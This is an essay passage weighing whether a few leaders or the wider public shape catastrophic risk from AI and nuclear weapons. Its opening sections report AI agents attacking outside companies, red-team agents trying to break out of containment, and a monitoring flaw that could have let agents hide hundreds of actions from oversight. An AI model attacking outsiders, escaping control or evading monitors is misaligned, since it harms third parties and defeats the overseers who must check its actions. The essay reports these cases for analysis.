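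The pauses were short, however. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the September incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, it had blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out, so that it could fix the flaws they found. A company whose agents attack outsiders can face lawsuits and lose customers, so OpenAI may have paused partly out of self-interest. It has shown that a leading company can stop for days or weeks after a visible failure, but nobody has yet shown that one can stop for a year because of a danger that hasn't materialised.

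OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence about the speed of research, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it internally to build the next one, which is the use that worries Amodei most. But it shows that commercial pressure didn't force OpenAI to sell everything it had built.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined principles for a law and described what the company was already doing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time. It had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Yet *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article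 on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, with Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic accepted alone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the proposed legal delay at possibly 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. One would expect roughly this from a company that cares about safety but is afraid of falling behind. Competition seems to reduce what Anthropic will do alone, but not to zero.

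Verification is also still incomplete. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they hadn't verified the fixes. There is also no binding rule yet. According to Punto Informatico, the Democratic majority in the new Congress makes a law more likely, although Trump could veto it.

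### Who made the race

Today's AI leaders helped create the competition that constrains them. The newsletter Obsolete objects that Amodei chose to pursue AI while believing that it threatened human extinction, and so decided for everyone else. Mowshowitz adds that a company racing to build superintelligence induces others to race. If they are right, the founders of AI companies had more counterfactual influence when they decided to enter the race than they have now. How much more depends on whether somebody else would have founded a similar company a year later, which nobody knows.

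Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field, but he thinks it can also make its rivals more careful. He calls this a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can reward caution as well as speed. The evidence is his own account, though, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job.

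Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who can keep that promise has some choice about whether to stay in the race. He rejects a pause because he thinks AI has great benefits, can be built safely and must not reach authoritarian states first. His belief that AI can be built safely has nothing to do with competition, so a leader in his position who thought safety was harder might decide differently.

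Karpf accepts that the race is real and makes the risks worse, but denies that it is inevitable. Companies race because the market rewards it, and regulation can change what the market rewards. If he is right, the important decision belongs to legislators rather than chief executives, and an ordinary person has reason to care less about the character of whoever runs OpenAI and more about the fine in the race game. The hard part is passing such a rule and making it cover enough of the players.

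### Many small harms

Competitors in a race could agree to stop, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path to catastrophe with no single decision to influence. In this "accumulative" account, many smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. By contrast, the usual "decisive" account is that one extremely capable AI system causes a sudden disaster.

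Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven trading had already made unstable. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

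The cyberattackers, in a sense, took the final step, but a more resilient society might have survived the attack. Thousands of earlier decisions by companies, security agencies, employers and legislators made it fatal. Catching the attackers would leave society just as vulnerable to the next shock. Kasirzadeh compares this gradual weakening to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. These connections are a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to last forever, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. She also acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops would interact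 or which warning signs would show that a system was close to breaking. The accumulative account therefore describes a way that things could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

The account also does not fully refute the concentration claim. In her scenario a handful of technology companies hold most of the AI capabilities, so a few people might make a large share of the small decisions. A company with a billion users can do a lot of harm through a product setting that its leaders do not see as affecting the survival of civilisation. But the account does undermine the hope of preventing catastrophe by winning over a leader at one crucial moment.

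Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both paths. For the decisive path, she suggests central controls like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative path, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Ordinary people can do more on this second path. For example, an engineer who makes a power grid easier to restart would reduce the damage from many shocks, including some unrelated to AI.

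### Destruction within reach of many

The challenge from spreading technology differs from those based on competition and accumulated harm because it is compatible with the view that a single person's choice might be decisive. The objection is that we cannot know in advance who that person will be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we change how the world is governed.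 By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials, at least a few people in a population of billions would want to use one. Police can't watch everybody closely enough to stop them, and no existing world authority could get every country to control the materials. Bostrom calls this combination of weak policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives the "semi-anarchic default condition".

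Bostrom also describes black balls that don't depend on lone killers. In one kind of vulnerable world, which resembles the race game, a few powerful states have a strong incentive to strike first. In another, which resembles climate change, many people each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating. Bostrom claims only that we can't be confident his hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

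If it is true, a government would need to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time to stop every home bomb-maker, and an international body would need to make sure that no country opted out. Fear of widely available destructive technology thus becomes an argument for giving a few people great power, which Bostrom recognises could serve a tyranny.

Accidents could matter even more than malice. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines a world of ten billion people in which just 500 have access to a "doomsday button". None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1% chance of doing so by accident in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid an accident is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of disaster within the decade is about 99%.

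The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed 1% chance per person. With a 0.1% chance each, the total falls to about 39%, and with 0.01% it falls to about 5%. The total stays below 1% per decade only if each person's chance is no more than about one in 50,000. The calculation also assumes that the accidents are independent. If all 500 buttons relied on the same safety lock, and the only danger was a 1% chance that the lock failed, the total risk would be 1%.

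Replacing any one of the five hundred people with a perfectly careful person would lower the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. Putting a better lock on every button would do much more good than choosing better people. A believer in the concentration claim could still say that the five hundred determine the outcome, because they are a tiny fraction of humanity.

Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that anyone who set out to cause human extinction would have to want both to die and to kill everyone else. That excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, whose aims require survivors. It leaves some apocalyptic believers and some individuals like school shooters, who might want everyone else to die with them. But a catastrophe short of extinction doesn't require such an extreme motive, and an attacker could cause one while hoping to survive it.

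In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the security researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found no existing terrorist group with both the will and the means to destroy humanity. Several groups had wanted to, but their ambitions far exceeded their capabilities. The researchers think a direct attack on that scale would require extraordinary resources. A weaker group might still contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging efforts to prevent one, but only if many other things had already gone wrong. For example, it might disable a spacecraft on its way to deflect an asteroid. They judge the risk extremely low in the near to medium term.

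This is good evidence that destruction is not already within reach of many. It is weaker evidence about what happens if technology supplies the missing means. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks, small improvements at each step can quickly add up, and Amodei counts the misuse of AI for bioterrorism among the serious risks. If technology does supply the means, the important decisions would be about who can get it, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Relatively few people make those decisions, at least for now.

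### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people can also cause a disaster that most of them would have prevented. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that several scientists each discover how to make a dangerous virus spread through the air, and each must judge whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. If even one of them publishes, everyone has the method. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic scientist, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

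The table below shows how much the decision rule matters when five people judge the same action. It assumes that their errors in estimating the action's value are independent and typically about as large as the true harm or benefit.

| Who must approve the action | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
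| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

A single person would take the harmful action only 16% of the time. Adding four equally sensible people raises the chance to 58% if any one of them can act alone. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates that danger but blocks more than half of the beneficial actions. A majority vote prevents most of the harmful actions and allows most of the beneficial ones.

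Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position share their information, follow the group's decision, or at least ask why nobody else has acted. Real experts don't judge independently, just as two officials looking at the same false alarm don't. This makes the curse weaker than in the table, but it also makes a vote less effective at correcting it.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies that each decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. With five companies, as in the table, persuading one never to release the harmful model would lower the chance that any company releases it from 58% to 50%. Getting all five to accept a majority decision would lower it to 3%.

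## The view that the public limits what the few can do

A president who can order a nuclear launch alone still needs voters to win office, taxpayers to fund the missiles and officers to maintain them. The head of an AI company needs engineers, customers and investors. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, or seem likely to, the decision-makers have to take some account of what they want.

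### Why leaders depend on other people

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, gave the best-known version of this idea. He argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that no ruler has "self-generating power". A dictator who wants to arrest an opponent needs police officers to make the arrest, clerks to keep the files and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of them can work slowly, lose the paperwork or stay at home. Sharp says that a ruler weakens roughly in proportion to how far people cut off the sources of the ruler's power (*Social Power and Political Freedom*, excerpts from his work published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016).

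Some people's refusal to cooperate has more effect than others'. In January 2019, 35 days into a shutdown of the US government, about ten air traffic controllers stayed away from work. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped, and within hours Donald Trump agreed to reopen the government. Millions of people with less critical jobs could have stayed at home with less effect. Most people who refuse alone lose their jobs or go to prison without weakening the leaders they oppose, so people need some reason to think others will join them before they refuse.

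The Australian social scientist Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects is too simple. Many people are a bit of both, and institutions such as markets and bureaucracies can keep them cooperating without orders from a ruler. For example, an engineer who dislikes the race between AI companies may keep working at one because they have a mortgage to pay.

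In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues use the term *winning coalition* for the people a leader has to keep satisfied to stay in office. This may be a few hundred generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship, but it is a large fraction of the voters in a democracy. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the leader can give each of them $1 million. If it has 10 million members, each would get only $100, so the leader will probably please them more by building something they can all use, such as flood defences.

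Protection against a global catastrophe is a benefit of this kind, because a government can't easily provide it to its friends alone. The theory therefore implies that leaders with large coalitions have more reason to provide it. But a dictator's generals would also die in a nuclear war, so leaders with small coalitions still have some reason to avoid one. Voters may also reward a leader more for a tax cut they notice than for preventing a disaster they never see.

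These theories explain how the public could limit leaders, but not how often it does. To show that a movement changed a decision, a historian has to find the official who changed course and evidence of why. Minutes taken at the time are better evidence than an interview thirty years later, when the official may want to flatter the movement or may have forgotten.

### The campaign against nuclear testing

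The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford 2003). An American test in 1954, Bravo, caused the most alarm. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

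World opinion worried President Eisenhower almost at once. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that a pause in testing would put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained. Burr and Montford take this from the record of the meeting, so it isn't a later attempt to please anyone. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule the commission, and testing didn't pause for another four years.

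During those years the alarm turned into a movement. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner follows Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, a large American magazine. In 1956 Cousins helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, to campaign for an end to nuclear testing. In 1957 he helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which 48 prominent Americans signed. Similar groups formed in other countries. In Britain, the largest marches to or from the nuclear weapons centre at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

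Stevenson lost badly, so American voters had not punished Eisenhower for continuing the tests, but he stopped them anyway in 1958. PeaceVoice reports that his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had warned him that the political losses from more testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". The Soviet Union had also announced in March that it was stopping, which made the United States look worse if it continued. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and most underground tests down to five. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after they finished. Public opinion gave him a reason to stop, the Soviet announcement made it urgent, and the scientists' findings weakened the best argument against stopping, which was that violations could not be detected.

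The halt lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy ordered underground tests two weeks later. Wittner (2017) quotes an American official, Adrian Fisher, who recalled people picketing the White House and said that this was why "we didn't resume atmospheric testing". This can't be right as stated, because the declassified record shows that the United States resumed atmospheric testing in the spring of 1962. The protests might explain part of the delay of about seven months.

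Talks on a treaty then stalled over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit each country to check for secret underground tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought he had an understanding with the Americans and got his colleagues to accept two or three inspections. He felt betrayed when Kennedy's negotiators asked for eight to ten.

Cousins visited Khrushchev twice. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to help improve relations between the Vatican and Moscow, and Kennedy added a message of his own about the test ban. On the second visit, in April 1963, Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev, who finally accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding but said that Kennedy had to make the next move. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people an end to the Cold War. He sent in a 16-page draft, and American University, where Kennedy spoke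 on 10 June, says that the final text included some of the draft's language. Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, thought that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech by itself. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Just over six weeks after the speech, negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

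The treaty still needed approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. Cousins ran a citizens' committee that campaigned for it alongside the White House, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19, with 14 more votes than required.

Cousins is an awkward example of public power because he edited a national magazine and could get a private meeting with the president, so in some ways he was one of the few. Wittner admits this but thinks leading a mass movement magnified Cousins's influence. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, describes Cousins's role as both small and important. It is easier to credit the movement with putting a test ban on the agenda than with the particular deal reached in 1963.

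Kennedy and Khrushchev also had their own reasons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that by the 1970s the United States might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. His advisers were especially worried about China, and he told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would join in action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, but he wanted to isolate China and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments.

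The treaty's terms suggest how much each motive mattered. The treaty stopped the three countries from putting more of the fallout that frightened the public into the air, but it let them continue testing underground, which was what their weapons designers needed most. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it only after the White House had met their conditions on future testing. The inspection dispute also helps explain why the treaty covered atmospheric but not underground tests, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests without sending inspectors. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty was a success for public health and made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons. The health benefit was large. In a tentative 2001 study, American government researchers estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests might have killed more than 11,000 people in the United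 States.

Cousins had hoped that a test ban would lead to disarmament. Instead, activism declined sharply from the mid-1960s, partly because many people took the treaty as proof that the danger had passed. A government that gives the public part of what it asks for may face much less pressure to provide the rest. The public's representatives can also block a safety measure, as the Senate did in 1999 when it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States still hasn't ratified it.

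### The Nuclear Freeze

The next large movement began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan became president the next year and expanded the American arsenal, while some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched in New York and gathered in Central Park to support a freeze. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution that August. In November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot, and in May 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution by a wide margin.

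Reagan opposed the Freeze, but he softened his tone. In an April 1982 radio address he said nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told protesters, "I'm with you." Talks with the Soviet Union on long-range weapons opened in June. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner in an interview that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane had little reason to exaggerate the influence of a movement he opposed, though he too was recalling events from years before.

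In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf describes three ways protest can lead American governments to seek arms control talks. It can make a president fear losing votes, strengthen supporters of talks in Congress, or give ideas to officials who already want to negotiate. The Freeze is a fairly clear example of the second. In 1983 Reagan needed votes for the MX, a new long-range missile. A group of moderate legislators, including Al Gore and Les Aspin, offered their support if he took a more flexible position in the arms talks, and he agreed in writing. Most voters had never heard of this bargain, but it got Reagan the missile and gave the legislators something to show constituents who wanted a freeze.

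The movement is harder to connect to the biggest agreement of the decade, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. Hundreds of thousands protested in Bonn, London and other cities. In November 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own in the same class.

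At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, Stanley Riveles, a former American arms control official, said that the Reagan administration expected the Soviets to refuse the zero option, and that the offer was a ploy to win public support for the new missiles. Riveles agreed that protesters had influence but objected to Wittner's picture of officials under siege, because governments have plenty of freedom to act and can influence public opinion themselves. The events that followed the offer support his view. The missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and a year later Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

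The treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles should also limit Reagan's planned missile defences, and that December the two leaders agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700.

Many historians attribute the treaty mainly to Gorbachev and Soviet interests. Military spending was a heavy burden on a stagnant economy, and some of the new American missiles could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. If these pressures led him to agree, the protesters had tried to stop a deployment that made a deal attractive to him. The timing also supports this explanation, because the protests peaked about four years before the treaty.

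But the Soviet economy was already in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who had walked out of the talks. Gorbachev had met Western scientists and doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and said his ideas drew on theirs. Riveles's account also supports the case that the movement mattered, perhaps more than he intended. If Reagan proposed the zero option to calm the public, then the protests helped produce an offer that Gorbachev later accepted almost unchanged. Most likely, protest affected what Reagan offered and Gorbachev decided what became of it. The Freeze itself, a halt to all testing, production and deployment, never happened.

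In *The Power of Protest*, Wittner makes the larger claim that the nuclear disarmament movement helps explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This is much harder to test because fear of retaliation would also explain the lack of nuclear attacks, at least between nuclear-armed states.

### Where the public has little hold

North Koreans can't threaten to vote Kim Jong Un out, as Americans could with Reagan. On whether Kim would be as sensitive to protest as earlier leaders, Wittner writes, "Perhaps so; perhaps not." Kim still depends on his soldiers and officials, in Sharp's terms, but by Bueno de Mesquita's account his coalition is small enough for him to buy its loyalty. A dictator may care about foreign opinion when he wants something from abroad, as Khrushchev did when he used a halt in testing to embarrass the Americans. But he can also ignore it, as Khrushchev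 did in 1961.

Secrecy weakens public pressure even in democracies. Atmospheric nuclear tests put radioactive material into food, so even people who never read a defence document had a reason to be angry. They had much less reason to notice underground tests. Secrecy probably has the same effect with AI. A model that a company uses only to build its successor may go unnoticed outside the company, whereas an attack by a model on another company makes the news.

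Nuclear launch decisions also leave no time for protest, so the public can influence them only in advance.

An agreement between several countries is harder still, because a movement may win in one country and fail in another. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years after the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop in 1963. Suppose each government has a 60% chance of agreeing to some limit, independently of the others. The chance that three governments all agree is about 22%, and for all nine nuclear-armed states it is about 1%. The odds are better than this because one government's agreement often makes the next more likely. A few countries can also start without the others, as those three did in 1963.

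### If leaders stop needing people

AI might weaken the public's hold on leaders by doing the work that leaders now need people to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies stay roughly in line with what people want because people control them deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and because governments and companies can't function without human work. It suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that we underestimate it because every society so far has depended on human work.

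The table shows how this dependence works for a state and how AI could remove it.

| What the state needs | How this protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | The state gains if its citizens are healthy, educated and productive | Most revenue comes from AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance replace many of them |
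| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply the law | AI systems draft, interpret and apply it |

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, one that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The change to AI can happen without anyone planning it, because a government that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that automates, and a company that keeps human staff may lose to cheaper rivals. Giving everyone an income from the profits of AI would keep people fed, but could make things worse politically, because they would depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them.

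*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion but focuses more on deliberate seizures of power. Large projects now need a lot of people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that anyone who wants to run Amazon or launch a coup needs many willing helpers, which limits how outrageous the plan can be. A government that locks up a worker still can't confiscate their ability to work. If AI systems did all the work, people could no longer put pressure on those in power by going on strike.

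A large workforce restrains its leaders only if the workers know what the project is for and can object without serious consequences. Most of the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project didn't know what they were building, so they had no chance to refuse.

Another objection is that retired people do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote, so perhaps everyone could live this way. The reply is that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and taxpayers whom the state does need, and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether elections would still constrain governments if no voter could withhold labour, military service or taxes. Norway gives some reason for hope, because it remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, though its democracy was already stable before the oil was found. Strong institutions may survive, at least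 for a time, after the conditions that helped create them are gone.

The argument also depends on how much work AI can take over, and when. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The questions were nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers are unreliable forecasts. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may turn out to be less capable than expected, developers may stay close to one another, and the people who have power now, including voters and the press, will resist losing it if they can tell what is happening.

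If the argument is even partly right, the public has more influence now than it will have later, and should use some of it on rules that will last. Requiring military AI systems to obey the law and not a particular leader is a good example, because soldiers and voters can still insist on it. But people who act early know less about what to ask for. If a campaign for such a law has a 10% chance of success today, and public leverage will halve in ten years, waiting until then makes sense only if what campaigners learn in the meantime would more than double their chances. That seems unlikely for basic protections and more likely for detailed technical standards.

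Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the gradual loss of human influence. Their argument is therefore more useful for understanding why the next few years might matter than for deciding what to do in that time.

### Giving the public a formal say

One way to make public influence last is to build it into how governments make decisions. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a revision of their 2021 paper, argues that ordinary citizens should help decide which catastrophic risks are worth taking. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when she and Luke Kemp wrote the original, which mainly criticised their own field.

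Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's paper "Democratising Risk" argues that research on existential risk relies too heavily on the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the beliefs that humans should develop into something better, that more happy lives are always better than fewer, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three, yet these beliefs affect what researchers count as a catastrophe. Under Nick Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. Most people would probably find this absurd, but nobody consulted them about the definition. Billionaires and a few elite universities dominate the field's funding and research, and its members increasingly advise governments.

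Cremer and Kemp argue that everyone should have a say because everyone bears the risk. They also think that voters act as a check on dangerous plans, since people rarely support a plan that might kill them. Finally, they think that large and varied groups make better decisions than a few experts. An eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet illustrates this last point in a simple case. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

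The theorem also implies that if each of 101 people has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading news report, they may be no better than one person. Cremer and Kemp rely on more recent work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a model that a varied group can beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on which answer is better once they see it, and people who disagree about whether to build a technology at all may never reach that agreement.

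Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case against leaving emergencies to leaders. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for a government's response to danger by taking extra powers, which often outlast the danger. One example is the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the threat of sudden war helped to justify. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the law gave leaders more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The study can't rule out every other difference between countries, but it doesn't support the idea that concentrated power saves lives.

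Cremer and Kemp favour putting policies on extreme risks before citizens' assemblies and then seeking wider public approval. Organisers choose an assembly's members at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many.

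The difference was that Irish politicians put the question to a binding vote. An assembly that can only advise still needs voters, legislators or protesters to make leaders listen. It is also too slow to judge a missile warning, though it could decide years earlier whether one person should be able to order a launch. It could likewise decide in advance what an AI company must prove before training a more powerful model.

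#### Can the public be trusted with such decisions?

Cremer and Kemp say that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% said they would approve of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. The public can also be too cautious. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, has probably prolonged the use of coal in some countries.

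One reply is that a survey records people's first reactions, whereas a citizens' assembly gives them time and information. Citizens who study climate change together often become more willing to act on it, but nobody has tested whether deliberation would reduce support for a nuclear strike in wartime. A better reply is that leaders and experts make mistakes too. If a launch or a risky training run needed approval from both leaders and a citizens' body, a reckless majority couldn't start a catastrophe alone.

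Wider access to the technology itself, however, can increase the number of people able to cause harm. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrated power could reduce some dangers. A single AI developer would have no rival to race, and fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. But the struggle to become that single developer might be extremely dangerous, since every competitor could lose everything. Regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks without putting one group in charge.

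Bostrom's argument for near-total surveillance, in case some future technology lets anyone destroy a city, is a harder test of this view. Cremer and Kemp reply that the organisations that would run the surveillance are often the ones building the most dangerous technologies, and that mass surveillance has a poor record of stopping terrorists in the United States. They would rather stop dangerous technologies early. Their example is a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, after which research on it seems to have declined. That was a fairly easy case, because nobody had shown that changing the weather could win a war. Governments will find it harder to give up a technology that brings wealth or military power, and if one ever did let anyone kill on a mass scale, a vote against it would not stop the few who wanted to use it.

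For AI, there are ways to spread the power to decide without spreading the means to do harm. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors.

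## Does it matter who holds the position?

Voting out a reckless leader, or persuading one to be careful, reduces the danger only if the likely alternative would have decided differently. Nobody can rerun a crisis with someone else in charge, so historians mostly argue case by case about how much difference a leader made. Economists and political scientists have found ways to measure this across many leaders at once, though mainly for economic growth rather than catastrophes.

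### Separating leadership from luck

The American economy grew by over 6% a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president, according to Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021). This doesn't show that Truman was good for growth, because growth also affects who holds office. Voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high, so a new leader often takes over in a bad year and gets the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Comparisons of how warlike leaders are have the same problem. A country that expects a war may choose a belligerent leader, and then fight because of the threat rather than the leader.

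Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or an accident. Recessions don't cause such deaths, so the timing of the change in leader is close to random. They left out assassinations because troubled times may provoke them. They found 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, including Mao Zedong's in 1976. For each one, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after.

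Average growth changes a lot from one five-year period to the next whoever is in charge, so they tested whether it changed more than usual after a death. In their model, the variance of the change (a measure of how widely it is spread) is:

2σ²/5 + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

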